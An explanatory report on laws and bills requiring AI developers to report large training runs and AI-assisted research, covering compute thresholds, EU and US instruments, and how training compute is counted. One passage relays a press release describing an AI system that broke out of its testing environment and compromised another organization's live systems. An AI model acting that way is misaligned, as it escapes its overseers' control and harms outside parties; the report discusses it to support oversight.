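# Mandatory reporting of large AI training runs and AI-assisted research: what developers must disclose and how the reports are checked

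## What are AI developers asked to report, and why?

The companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, have to tell public authorities some of what they are building and how they use it. The European Union and California already have such duties in force. New York and Illinois have enacted laws that take effect at the start of 2027, and members of the US House of Representatives have introduced bills that would create federal duties. Many duties depend on how much computation is used to develop a model. Some apply after a theft, an accident or the discovery of an ability, and two of the House bills deal with the growing use of AI to build more AI.

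### Training runs, compute and thresholds

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input such as a question into an output. A training run is the computation that sets the weights from data. Thousands of chips process text, images or other examples, measure the model's errors and repeatedly adjust the weights slightly, often for weeks or months. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, which is why several reporting rules cover the theft of weights.

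Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP) and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, and a model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it. The law article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens the amount of compute to the distance a car has traveled; FLOP per second would then be the car's speed. If a company runs 50,000 chips and each sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, together they perform 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second. They reach 10^25 FLOP in about 5.8 days and 10^26 FLOP in about 58 days.

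Lawmakers have chosen those two figures as compute thresholds, the amounts of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP and California's is 10^26 FLOP. A company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above a law's threshold is a frontier developer under that law.

Lawmakers like compute as a measure because a company can estimate it before a run and count it afterwards, and because runs of this size cost so much that a threshold doesn't affect universities and small firms. But compute is a rough proxy for danger, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds* recommends using a threshold as a filter to select models for closer scrutiny. Training methods also improve, and the article cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. If that pace held for three years, a capability that once took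 10^26 FLOP would take about 6 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold. A threshold that isn't updated would then miss models as capable as the ones it was written to cover.

### Internal use, research automation and self-improvement

Internal use means a developer's use of its own model inside the company, whether or not the public can use that model too. Laws that grew out of product regulation handle it awkwardly. The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market (reproduced in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff; Kodama and Chen, 2026). California's law covers internal use, but only through the catastrophic risks that may arise from it.

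One internal use of AI that gets special attention is AI research automation, the use of AI systems to do the work of AI research and development, from writing code to choosing experiments. It can lead to self-improvement, in which an AI system materially speeds up the development of more capable systems, including its own successors. But a company might hand most of its programming to AI and still progress no faster, because it is waiting for chips, for experiments to finish or for people to review the results. Knowing the share of code that AI writes is therefore not enough for a regulator to tell whether development has sped up.

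### Why governments want the information

A developer knows how large its training runs are, how the resulting models perform in tests and how much of its own research they now do. Outsiders see very little beyond the products the company releases. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an August 2026 press release from his office about one of the House bills, uses this gap to argue for the bill. The largest laboratories increasingly use their own systems to run experiments and write code, and their most advanced systems are not always the ones the public sees. The release describes an episode in which an AI system broke out of its testing environment during an internal evaluation and compromised another organization's live systems. No federal agency had advance visibility into the episode.

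*Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Rep. Moran's office, makes a similar complaint in support of another bill, saying that the United States has had no clear and formal way to learn when something goes wrong. Both are sponsors' statements, written to win support, and Moran's is truer of the federal government than of the country as a whole, because California has required reports of certain safety incidents since January 2026. The gap looks wider for the use of AI in research, and some employees of AI companies agree. Whitesides's office cites Pacing the Frontier, a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately.

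Regulators also have reason to want notice of a large run before anyone has tested the finished model, because larger runs sometimes produce abilities that smaller ones gave no hint of. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Early versions scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers reply that such jumps come from the way the tests score answers, and that a finer measure would show steady improvement. If they are right, a regulator could extrapolate from models already on the market, and early notice of any single run would be less useful. The article argues that the coarse measure is often the one that matters, as with how often a self-driving car crashes.

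Reporting also carries a risk, because a description of a model's most dangerous abilities, or of a company's research methods, is valuable to thieves and competitors. The bills try to reduce this risk by limiting who may read the reports. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which is Moran's bill, would also bar governments from using a company's report to regulate it or to bring an enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. Companies would have less to fear from reporting candidly, but regulators could do less with what they learned.

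### What the reports are about, and what form they take

Developers are asked to report training runs, the use of AI in research, and signs of self-improvement. The main thing to report about a training run is that a model has crossed a compute threshold or soon will. For research, a regulator would want to know how much of the work AI does and how much of that happens without human review. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), Whitesides's bill, has provisions on both points. Moran's bill addresses signs of self-improvement most directly. It would make it reportable when a model, unprompted, shows that it can materially accelerate or automate the development of advanced AI, provided the developer sees serious implications for national security or public safety.

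These subjects reach the authorities in several forms:

- A notification is a one-time report that a model has crossed a threshold or will cross it.
- A periodic report falls due at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has gone wrong. In California, as Kodama and Chen explain, large developers send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify.
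- An incident report follows a specified event within a set time, which ranges from hours to weeks depending on the law and the event.

The type of report affects what a regulator can infer when none arrives. A regulator expecting a quarterly summary will notice if it is missing. But if no incident report arrives, there may have been no incident, or the developer may have overlooked or concealed one. Notifications have the same problem, because a regulator that receives none cannot tell whether a company has no large run or is hiding one.

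Some duties fit none of these forms. Under Whitesides's bill, developers would hand over information about AI-driven research when a federal official requested it. Several laws also require large developers to publish a frontier AI framework, which tells the public and the regulator how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the broadest of the federal bills, would also require large developers to register by filing a yearly statement of their names, addresses, main owners and contact persons. They could not lawfully develop or operate a frontier model without filing it. The statement would contain nothing about the size of any training run.

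### Reporting, auditing, verification and enforcement

Discussions of these laws often confuse reporting, auditing, verification and enforcement. Suppose a company tells a regulator that it trained a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under California's threshold. Sending that figure is reporting. In an audit, an independent party examines whether the company did what the law or its own published framework requires, for instance whether it followed its stated procedure for counting FLOP. Verification means testing the figure against evidence that the company does not fully control, such as a chip supplier's sales records or a utility's record of the power a data center drew. Enforcement means that the authorities use fines or court orders against the company if it broke the law.

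Each step can succeed while another fails. A company can pass an audit of its procedures and still report the wrong number because those procedures left something out. Even when a regulator verifies the number, that does not establish whether the model is safe.

The bills' use of terms like "audit" and "verification" adds to the confusion. The FRONTIER Act would require an annual audit of whether a large developer follows its own framework. For the very largest developers, it would also require "independent verification organizations", licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework and the safeguards behind it are good enough. Both kinds of examiner would have wide access to the developer's records, staff and systems, but this evidence comes from inside the company. Judging the quality of safeguards is harder and more useful than checking compliance, but it is still different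 from testing a reported fact against outside evidence.

### The main instruments and where they stand

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained what *The Role of Compute Thresholds* calls the first living example of a compute threshold. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in 2024 to make the order's reporting requirements a regular duty, but President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025, and the rule never became final. Since then, the binding American rules have come from the states. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, lists California, New York and Illinois as the states that have enacted oversight of frontier AI.

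| Instrument | Threshold and developers covered | Who receives the reports | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 and the rule proposed under it | 10^26 operations; companies developing such models | US Commerce Department | No legal force: order revoked in January 2025, rule never final |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP; developers of models on the EU market, unless the AI Office grants a waiver | AI Office of the European Commission | Law; duties since August 2025, enforcement scheduled from August 2026 |
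| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | California Office of Emergency Services | Law, in force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP and more than $500 million in annual revenue | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Law; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | State authorities | Law; takes effect at the start of 2027, audits from 2028 |
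| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | More than 10^26 operations; more duties at two higher tiers of revenue and AI spending | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | House bill, not passed |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | Capability or other thresholds, for the Commerce Secretary to set | Secretary of Commerce | House bill, not passed |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act (H.R. 10180) | No compute threshold; developers that sign federal testing agreements | Director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | House bill, not passed |

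In the EU, developers can follow a Code of Practice that explains how to comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's safety requirements apply regardless. Kodama and Chen note that a company which declines to sign, as Meta did, must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means.

The financial thresholds in the American texts also leave gaps. California's test uses revenue in the previous calendar year, so a well-funded start-up that has trained a very large model but sells little stays out of the stricter tier. Under the FRONTIER Act, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, a developer counts as large if it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months. For the very large tier, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. This test would cover many start-ups that California's misses,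 but not a company with almost no revenue.

Whitesides's bill is the narrowest of the three. Its disclosure duty would apply only through agreements in which developers voluntarily let NIST evaluate a model before release. NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates advanced models. The bill would forbid new agreements of this kind without the disclosure clause, but a company could avoid the duty by not signing an agreement.

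None of the three bills got far in 2026. As of September, the legislative tracker LegiScan listed no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to committee on July 23 (*US HB9925*, 2026). In late August, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, was still pressing for a committee session to amend and vote on it, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) shows Moran's bill in committee from June 25, with no co-sponsor. PRIA's tracker entry, *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act*, lists that bill as introduced, with a Republican co-sponsor who joined on August 27. Even the eleven AI bills that committees approved over the summer had not reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

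Any bill that has not passed when a new Congress sits in January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Whether they do matters to the states, because the FRONTIER Act would bar them from imposing their own duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. Trahan's office says the clause targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, had similar language that could have displaced state laws on frontier developers, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) pointed out.

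## What must a developer say about a large training run?

Of the laws passed so far by the US federal government, US states and the EU, only the EU AI Act requires developers to tell the authorities about individual large training runs. A similar rule that the US Commerce Department drafted in 2024, which never took effect, would have required companies to report further in advance, covering runs planned for the next six months. Later American laws and bills use training compute to determine which companies they cover, but require those companies to report on other matters.

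### The American duty that never took effect

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from two groups, the first being companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to. These are very large models with a broad range of uses that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The companies would have to report their current and planned training, who owned and held the model weights, how they protected the training and the weights from attackers, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for a model's flaws and dangerous abilities.

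The other group was anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, meaning a set of machines networked closely enough to train one model together. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power.

The order also set thresholds that applied until Commerce wrote its own. They covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. They also covered any computing cluster in a single data center with internal networking faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. Until official testing guidance existed, the red-team results had to cover help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The order did not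 mention AI research automation.

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, began by sending a one-time mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The rule it proposed that September in the Federal Register (2024) would have made this reporting an ongoing requirement.

A company that was conducting a run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned one within six months, would have had to notify the Bureau by email by the next quarterly date (January 15, April 15, July 15 or October 15). The Bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. It would have had 14 days to resubmit incomplete answers and seven days to respond to any request for clarification. For example, a company that in March planned a run for August would have had to notify the Bureau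 by April 15. If the questions arrived a week later, its answers would have been due on May 22, about ten weeks before the run began.

Most of the disclosure would therefore have come in companies' answers to the Bureau's questions. The questions had to cover the topics in the executive order, but the draft said they "may not be limited to" those topics, so the Bureau could have asked about research automation without changing the rule. A company could not have known in advance everything it would have to disclose.

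Once a company had reported a run or a cluster, it would have had to email the Bureau for each of the next seven quarters, even if only to affirm that it had nothing new to report. The Bureau would have noticed a missing email from one of these companies, but the requirement would not have helped it identify companies that had never filed.

The draft changed the order's definition of a cluster by raising the minimum networking speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the requirement that the machines be in one data center, which would have covered clusters spread over several sites. The computing threshold stayed at 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would complete 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs reach only part of their chips' theoretical speed, and at 40 percent the same run would take 29 days.

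The two thresholds did not match. The 50,000 chips in the earlier example finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 58 days. If they are running at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, their combined maximum is 5 × 10^19 operations per second, which is half the cluster threshold. Their owner would have had to report the run but not the cluster. Cluster reports were still useful as a second source, since they would have shown the Bureau who could carry out a large run, whether or not anyone had announced one.

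When the Bureau published the draft, it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It also noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the model threshold, so at first companies would mostly have reported plans.

### The legal power, and what industry objected to

Congress had not passed a law on AI reporting, so Commerce relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute. The section lets the president demand information, require reports and inspect premises to administer the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Commerce argued that makers of military equipment would soon build these models into their products, so the government needed to know which models were coming, whether they were reliable and how well their developers protected them. It also argued that the government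 had to prepare for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons.

The argument treated AI developers as suppliers to the defense industry, and critics found this unconvincing. In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2024) treats the comment by the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, as representative of their objections. The foundation called the Act an emergency statute that the government should not use in ordinary times for purposes with no direct link to defense production. A permanent reporting duty was indeed new. Earlier administrations had used section 705 mainly for one-off industry surveys, including one in 1994 that covered AI.

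Bullock nevertheless thought the legal objection was weak. The section's wording is broad, the Act's definition of national defense includes things like critical infrastructure, and presidents of both parties had used the Act for purposes far from weapons production, such as supplying California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000–2001. The draft never became final, so no court had to decide the question.

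The companies that would have had to report mostly accepted the principle of reporting and argued about the details. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked to report twice a year, with more time to answer questions and secure handling of the answers. OpenAI wanted the Bureau to collect only standardized information relevant to national security and to limit what it used the information for.

The trade associations focused on how often reports would be due. CCIA (2024), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wanted them once or twice a year, and SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, warned of "significant operational burdens" from quarterly reports. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for annual reports and disputed the Bureau's estimate that the rule would take new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year, or an average of 333 hours for each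 of 15 companies. The Chamber said its members expected to spend more time than that, because the answers would need staff from computing infrastructure, model testing, forecasting and legal teams. It also asked for an exemption from freedom-of-information requests, although the draft already promised to treat the answers as confidential, as the Defense Production Act requires.

Annual reporting would have given the government older information and no advance notice of some runs. With quarterly dates and a six-month horizon, any run that a company planned at least three months ahead would appear in a report before it started. If a company reported every January with the same horizon, it could begin a run in September and not report it until the following January. The associations could have addressed this by proposing a longer horizon, but plans a year out are much less reliable.

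*Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, raised a more basic objection to using compute thresholds at all.

Executive Order 14110 instructed the Commerce Department to collect reports on training runs and computing clusters. That instruction ended when the order was revoked on January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and no federal duty to report on either has replaced it. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could try to use the act to require reports again, as long as Congress keeps renewing it.

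### The EU's two-week notice

The EU's AI Act puts extra obligations on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which includes any model whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. A model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Under *Article 52*, the developer must notify the European Commission "without delay" and at the latest within two weeks after the model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. Article 52 does not require regular updates.

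A developer can use the same notice to argue, with "sufficiently substantiated arguments", that its model's specific characteristics keep it from posing systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. The burden of proof is on the developer, and if the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model keeps its classification. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

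A developer that doesn't notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model may still face these duties, because the Commission can designate the model itself if it learns of it. The Commission can also designate models below 10^25 FLOP by applying other criteria in the Act, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider such a designation after six months, but must give new reasons.

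A second duty, to keep technical documentation, also applies to models below the threshold. Annex XI of the Act lists what the documentation must contain. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre that does not represent the Commission's views, quotes the parts about training. The developer must record the design of the model and its training process, the computational resources used (for example, the number of FLOP), the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. Developers send the Commission a short notice about the largest models automatically, but provide this fuller documentation only when the AI Office or a national authority requests it.

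Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the notices work. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secrets. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a list or a count of the notices it has received. It is also unclear how many notices it should have received. Erben and colleagues forecast how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007. They thought the threshold would catch too many models and recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP.

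On August 2, 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and on August 24 it sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### When a developer "knows" it will cross the line

The two-week period can start before the model exists, because it runs from when "it becomes known" that the model will pass the threshold. Article 52 does not say when that is. A passage from the Act's preamble, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, suggests an early date because it says that training takes considerable planning, including "the upfront allocation of compute resources". A company that has reserved tens of thousands of chips for three months should know roughly how much compute the training will use.

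Erben and colleagues identify six points in development at which a company knows progressively more. Their timings are approximate because companies reveal little about how they work.

| Point in development | When | What the developer knows | Drawback for a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Design concepts, approximate model size, the most compute it could have | Very high uncertainty |
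| 2. Architectural design | 1–3 months before | The model's structure, its rough size, the amount of data, a preliminary plan | Compute estimate still uncertain |
| 3. Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Tested design and training settings | Method may still change |
| 4. Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, committed resources | Little time for the regulator to prepare |
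| 5. Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual use | Company has already committed large sums |
| 6. End of training | Typically 2–6 months later | Final compute total | Too late to prevent anything |

Scaling experiments, the third point, are smaller trial runs from which engineers predict how the full run will behave.

Erben and colleagues choose the fourth point. By then the company has finished its trial runs, fixed the design and assigned the chips, so it can estimate the total with high confidence, but it hasn't yet used most of the compute. Earlier, a developer could fairly say it didn't know the total. If the duty began on the first day of training, the Commission would hear of the run only after the company had committed the money.

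The study is inconsistent about how much warning this would give. Its table places the commitment between a few days and two weeks before training, while its summary says developers are typically certain one to three weeks ahead. The summary recommends a first notice when developers settle the allocation of compute, which it estimates happens three to four weeks ahead.

The difference matters because developers have up to two weeks to notify the Commission. A developer that becomes certain three weeks before training starts, and takes the full two weeks, will notify the Commission a week before the run begins. If it becomes certain only four days before, it can notify the Commission ten days into the run. The words "without delay" ought to prevent that, but the only numerical deadline is two weeks.

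Commerce's draft rule would have required developers to report earlier, including plans up to six months ahead. Companies are still planning infrastructure at that point, and their figures are little better than guesses. The rule could accept such figures because the next quarterly report would correct them. A one-time notice gets no such correction, which is probably a good reason to wait for firmer numbers. Erben and colleagues would add later stages to the EU's system, with a fuller submission after training and another once the developer has finalized the model.

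For the first notice they suggest that developers supply:

- the number and type of chips for each phase of training
- the efficiency they expect from the chips, based on the trial runs
- the method and assumptions behind the compute estimate
- the shortest and longest planned duration
- a timeline with milestones and an expected completion date

The AI Office could use these figures to redo the calculation itself, but it would learn almost nothing from them about what the model will be able to do, as the study acknowledges. The study mentions the idea of having the developer predict the model's test results before the full run, since a company whose predictions turn out badly wrong doesn't understand its model well enough. Early notice also makes it hard to claim an exception, because the developer would have to argue that a model it hasn't trained yet poses no systemic risk, perhaps by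 comparing its design with that of existing models.

All this assumes that a training run has a clear beginning. Some developers may move to continuous training, where they keep updating one model and its total compute gradually rises. No single decision then commits the company to crossing the threshold, so Erben and colleagues suggest requiring a notice when the company adopts a training plan that will cross it within a set period. They would also count both companies' compute when one company takes another's model and trains it much further, and require a notice once the combined total is reasonably certain to pass the threshold.

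### What the American laws and bills ask for instead

The American states took the 10^26 figure from Executive Order 14110 but not its duty to report each run, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same at the federal level. In the U.S. House of Representatives text, the bill's yearly registration statement is mostly about ownership. A privately held developer would have to name everyone who has owned 5 percent or more of it at any point in the past five years, while a publicly traded one would name only owners of 50 percent or more. A company would have to renew its statement early if it transferred ownership of a frontier model or if the information changed materially. The Commerce Department would publish a list of the companies that had filed. New York's RAISE Act also provides for large developers to register.

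A regulator can use a register of this kind to find out whom to call in an emergency, but it is a poor warning of a new run. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company would have at least 90 days to file after it first qualified as a large developer. If it qualified by starting its first run above 10^26 FLOP, and the run took 58 days as in the example above, it could finish training a month before its statement was due.

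The bill would require a public report on each new model only when the developer releases it to others. The report would cover the release date, the intended uses, the assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and several other items, but not the amount of training compute. The government might learn of a model kept for internal use from the summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use that large developers would send every three months, but the bill doesn't require those summaries to describe training runs.

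The Trump administration's own approach does not use compute to decide which models are covered. Executive Order 14409, which the president signed on June 2, 2026, tells agencies to set up a classified test of AI models' abilities in cyberattack and defense. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) would let developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The 30 days count back from that limited release, which may come before the public one.

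The request in an earlier draft was reportedly for up to 90 days. The White House pulled that draft on May 21 after the president reportedly worried that it would hold back American companies competing with Chinese models, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's briefing *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

Participation is voluntary, and the order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or clearance. A developer may ask whether a model still under development qualifies, so the government could learn of a model before training ends, but only if the developer volunteers the information. For most models, the 30 days would fall well after the sixth point in the table above. By then the government could test the model itself and learn far more about its dangers than it would from a FLOP estimate, but it would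 have had no warning that the model was coming.

The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, sees possible gaps if major developers decline to take part, agencies define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also suggests that Congress consider the order alongside the administration's other measures and how they affect whether companies comply. One of those measures was a demand that Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. That demand may make other developers feel pressure to take part in the 30-day review, even though it is voluntary.

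## How is training compute counted, and what does the count miss?

A company whose model is near a threshold has to calculate its training compute before it knows which duties apply. Engineers estimate the total from either the chips they use or the design of the model, and the two estimates can fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

### Two ways to count

The hardware-based method starts from the machines:

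training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilization

A chip's peak speed is the speed on its maker's datasheet, and utilization is the average fraction of that speed the chips reach. Erben and colleagues put utilization in language-model training between 20 and 60 percent, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and for other calculations to finish.

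The parameter-based method uses the number of parameters (essentially the model's weights) and the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training data. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, the approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

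Suppose a company trains a dense model with 5 × 10^11 parameters on 3 × 10^13 tokens. The parameter-based method gives 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is under California's threshold. According to its records, the company used 50,000 chips for 60 days, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, at an average utilization of 40 percent. The hardware-based method then gives about 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over the threshold. The estimates differ by 15 percent, which a small error in utilization could explain. At 35 percent utilization, the hardware-based figure would be 9.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

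Larger gaps are common. Erben and colleagues compared both estimates for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, and they cite earlier work that puts the maximum at about two. Honest developers can disagree this much for several reasons:

- The hardware-based figure includes everything the chips did, such as minor operations that the formula ignores.
- Chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so an engineer who picks the wrong peak speed doubles or halves the result.
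- Long texts need extra operations. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25.
- Many models are not dense. A "mixture of experts" sends each token through only part of the network, and only the active parameters count.

Counting all of a model's parameters, instead of only those it uses per token, can overstate training compute by far more than a factor of two. A model with 10^12 parameters that uses 5 × 10^10 of them per token, trained on 3 × 10^13 tokens, counts as 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold. Multiplying by all the parameters would give 1.8 × 10^26.

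The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept any method, provided the developer believes its estimate is accurate to within 30 percent and documents its assumptions. The guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The company in the example could report either number under this rule, and the choice wouldn't matter in the EU because both are far above 10^25. Under California's SB 53, the company would be a frontier developer with only one of the two numbers. Neither that law's definition nor the FRONTIER Act's specifies a method or a margin of error.

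Erben and colleagues would require companies to report both estimates, partly because comparing them can help expose a false report. They would apply the threshold to the geometric mean of the two estimates (the square root of their product). In the example, this is 9.7 × 10^25, so the company would stay just under California's threshold. An annex to the same study instead recommends the harmonic mean, which gives 9.6 × 10^25.

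### What goes into the total

Developers now do much of their work on a model after pre-training, the initial run on a large body of data. In fine-tuning, they train the model on a smaller, selected set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and is trained to favor the responses that scored well. These stages used to add little to total training compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training it. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, they estimate that the later stages took roughly 20 percent of the compute budget.

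The EU, California and the FRONTIER Act all count these stages, but they differ on much else.

| | EU AI Act, with the 2025 guidelines | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 floating-point operations | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted | Counted |
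| Generating synthetic training data | Counted, unless the data is public | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Margin of error | 30 percent | None stated | None stated |
| Who can change the figure | Commission | State legislature | Under Secretary of Commerce, upward only |

The American definitions also cover other modifications if they are "material" (SB 53) or "substantial" (the FRONTIER Act). The FRONTIER Act's wording is awkward because, elsewhere in the House text, a "substantial modification" means a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights, which takes no training compute.

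Under the EU's broader rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including any that directly changes its parameters. They can leave out safety tests and other evaluations, failed experiments, and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning. Compute for an experiment doesn't count if engineers only learn from it, even if what they learn makes the final model much better.

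The simple formula can fail for reinforcement learning, because the model must make attempts before it can learn from them, and making them may take more compute than the learning. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is an extreme case. By Erben and colleagues' figures, it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move in its practice games and only 10^11 FLOP to learn from that move. Counting only the learning step would have missed more than 99 percent of the compute. The hardware-based method includes the search automatically, as long as the search runs on the developer's own chips.

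Synthetic data, which is training data that a model has generated, raises a similar problem. So does distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". Suppose the company in the example uses its finished model as the teacher for a student with 5 × 10^10 parameters. The teacher writes 10^13 tokens of text and the student trains on all of it. The student's total could be any of three figures:

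- 3 × 10^24 FLOP, if only the student's own training counts
- 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, if the count includes the teacher's work in writing the text (two operations per parameter for each token)
- about 10^26 FLOP, if it also includes the teacher's training

The Commission's guidelines lead to the middle figure, which puts the student over the EU's threshold. They exclude the teacher's training but include the generation of synthetic data, even data the developer throws away. If the developer kept only one text in ten, generation would take ten times as much compute. But if the developer made the data public, generation would not count, and the total would fall to 3 × 10^24. The Commission makes this exception because nobody may be able to tell published synthetic data from other public data.

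Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data that other developers could reuse. Otherwise, they argue, a company that generates its own data would report more compute than one that buys the same data. Their rule is easier to apply, but it fits the Act poorly because the Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

The American definitions probably give the lowest compute count, since they don't mention data generation. But New York's 2025 bill for the RAISE Act, according to *Beyond FLOPs* by the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, covered models distilled from larger ones even if the distilled models didn't pass 10^26 FLOP themselves. The larger model had to have taken more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million in compute, which were also the bill's thresholds for models that weren't distilled.

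### Training another company's model further

When a developer keeps training its own model, the EU treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to the old. Under the European Commission's rule, another company that trains the model further becomes responsible for the new version if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original posed systemic risk, the new version is presumed to pose it too, and the company must notify the Commission.

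For a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit is therefore 3 × 10^25. But a company that can't find out or estimate the original figure must use a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a systemic-risk model. A company that adds 10^25 FLOP to this model is then responsible for the new version only if it can't find out or estimate how much compute the original used. This will matter in practice because few developers publish their training compute.

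A series of modifications could also be missed. If three companies in turn each add 30 percent to the compute of the model they receive, its total compute more than doubles, but none of them reaches the one-third mark. The Commission calls the mark only indicative, so it could still assess such a case individually. When it wrote the guidelines, it expected few modifications to reach the mark.

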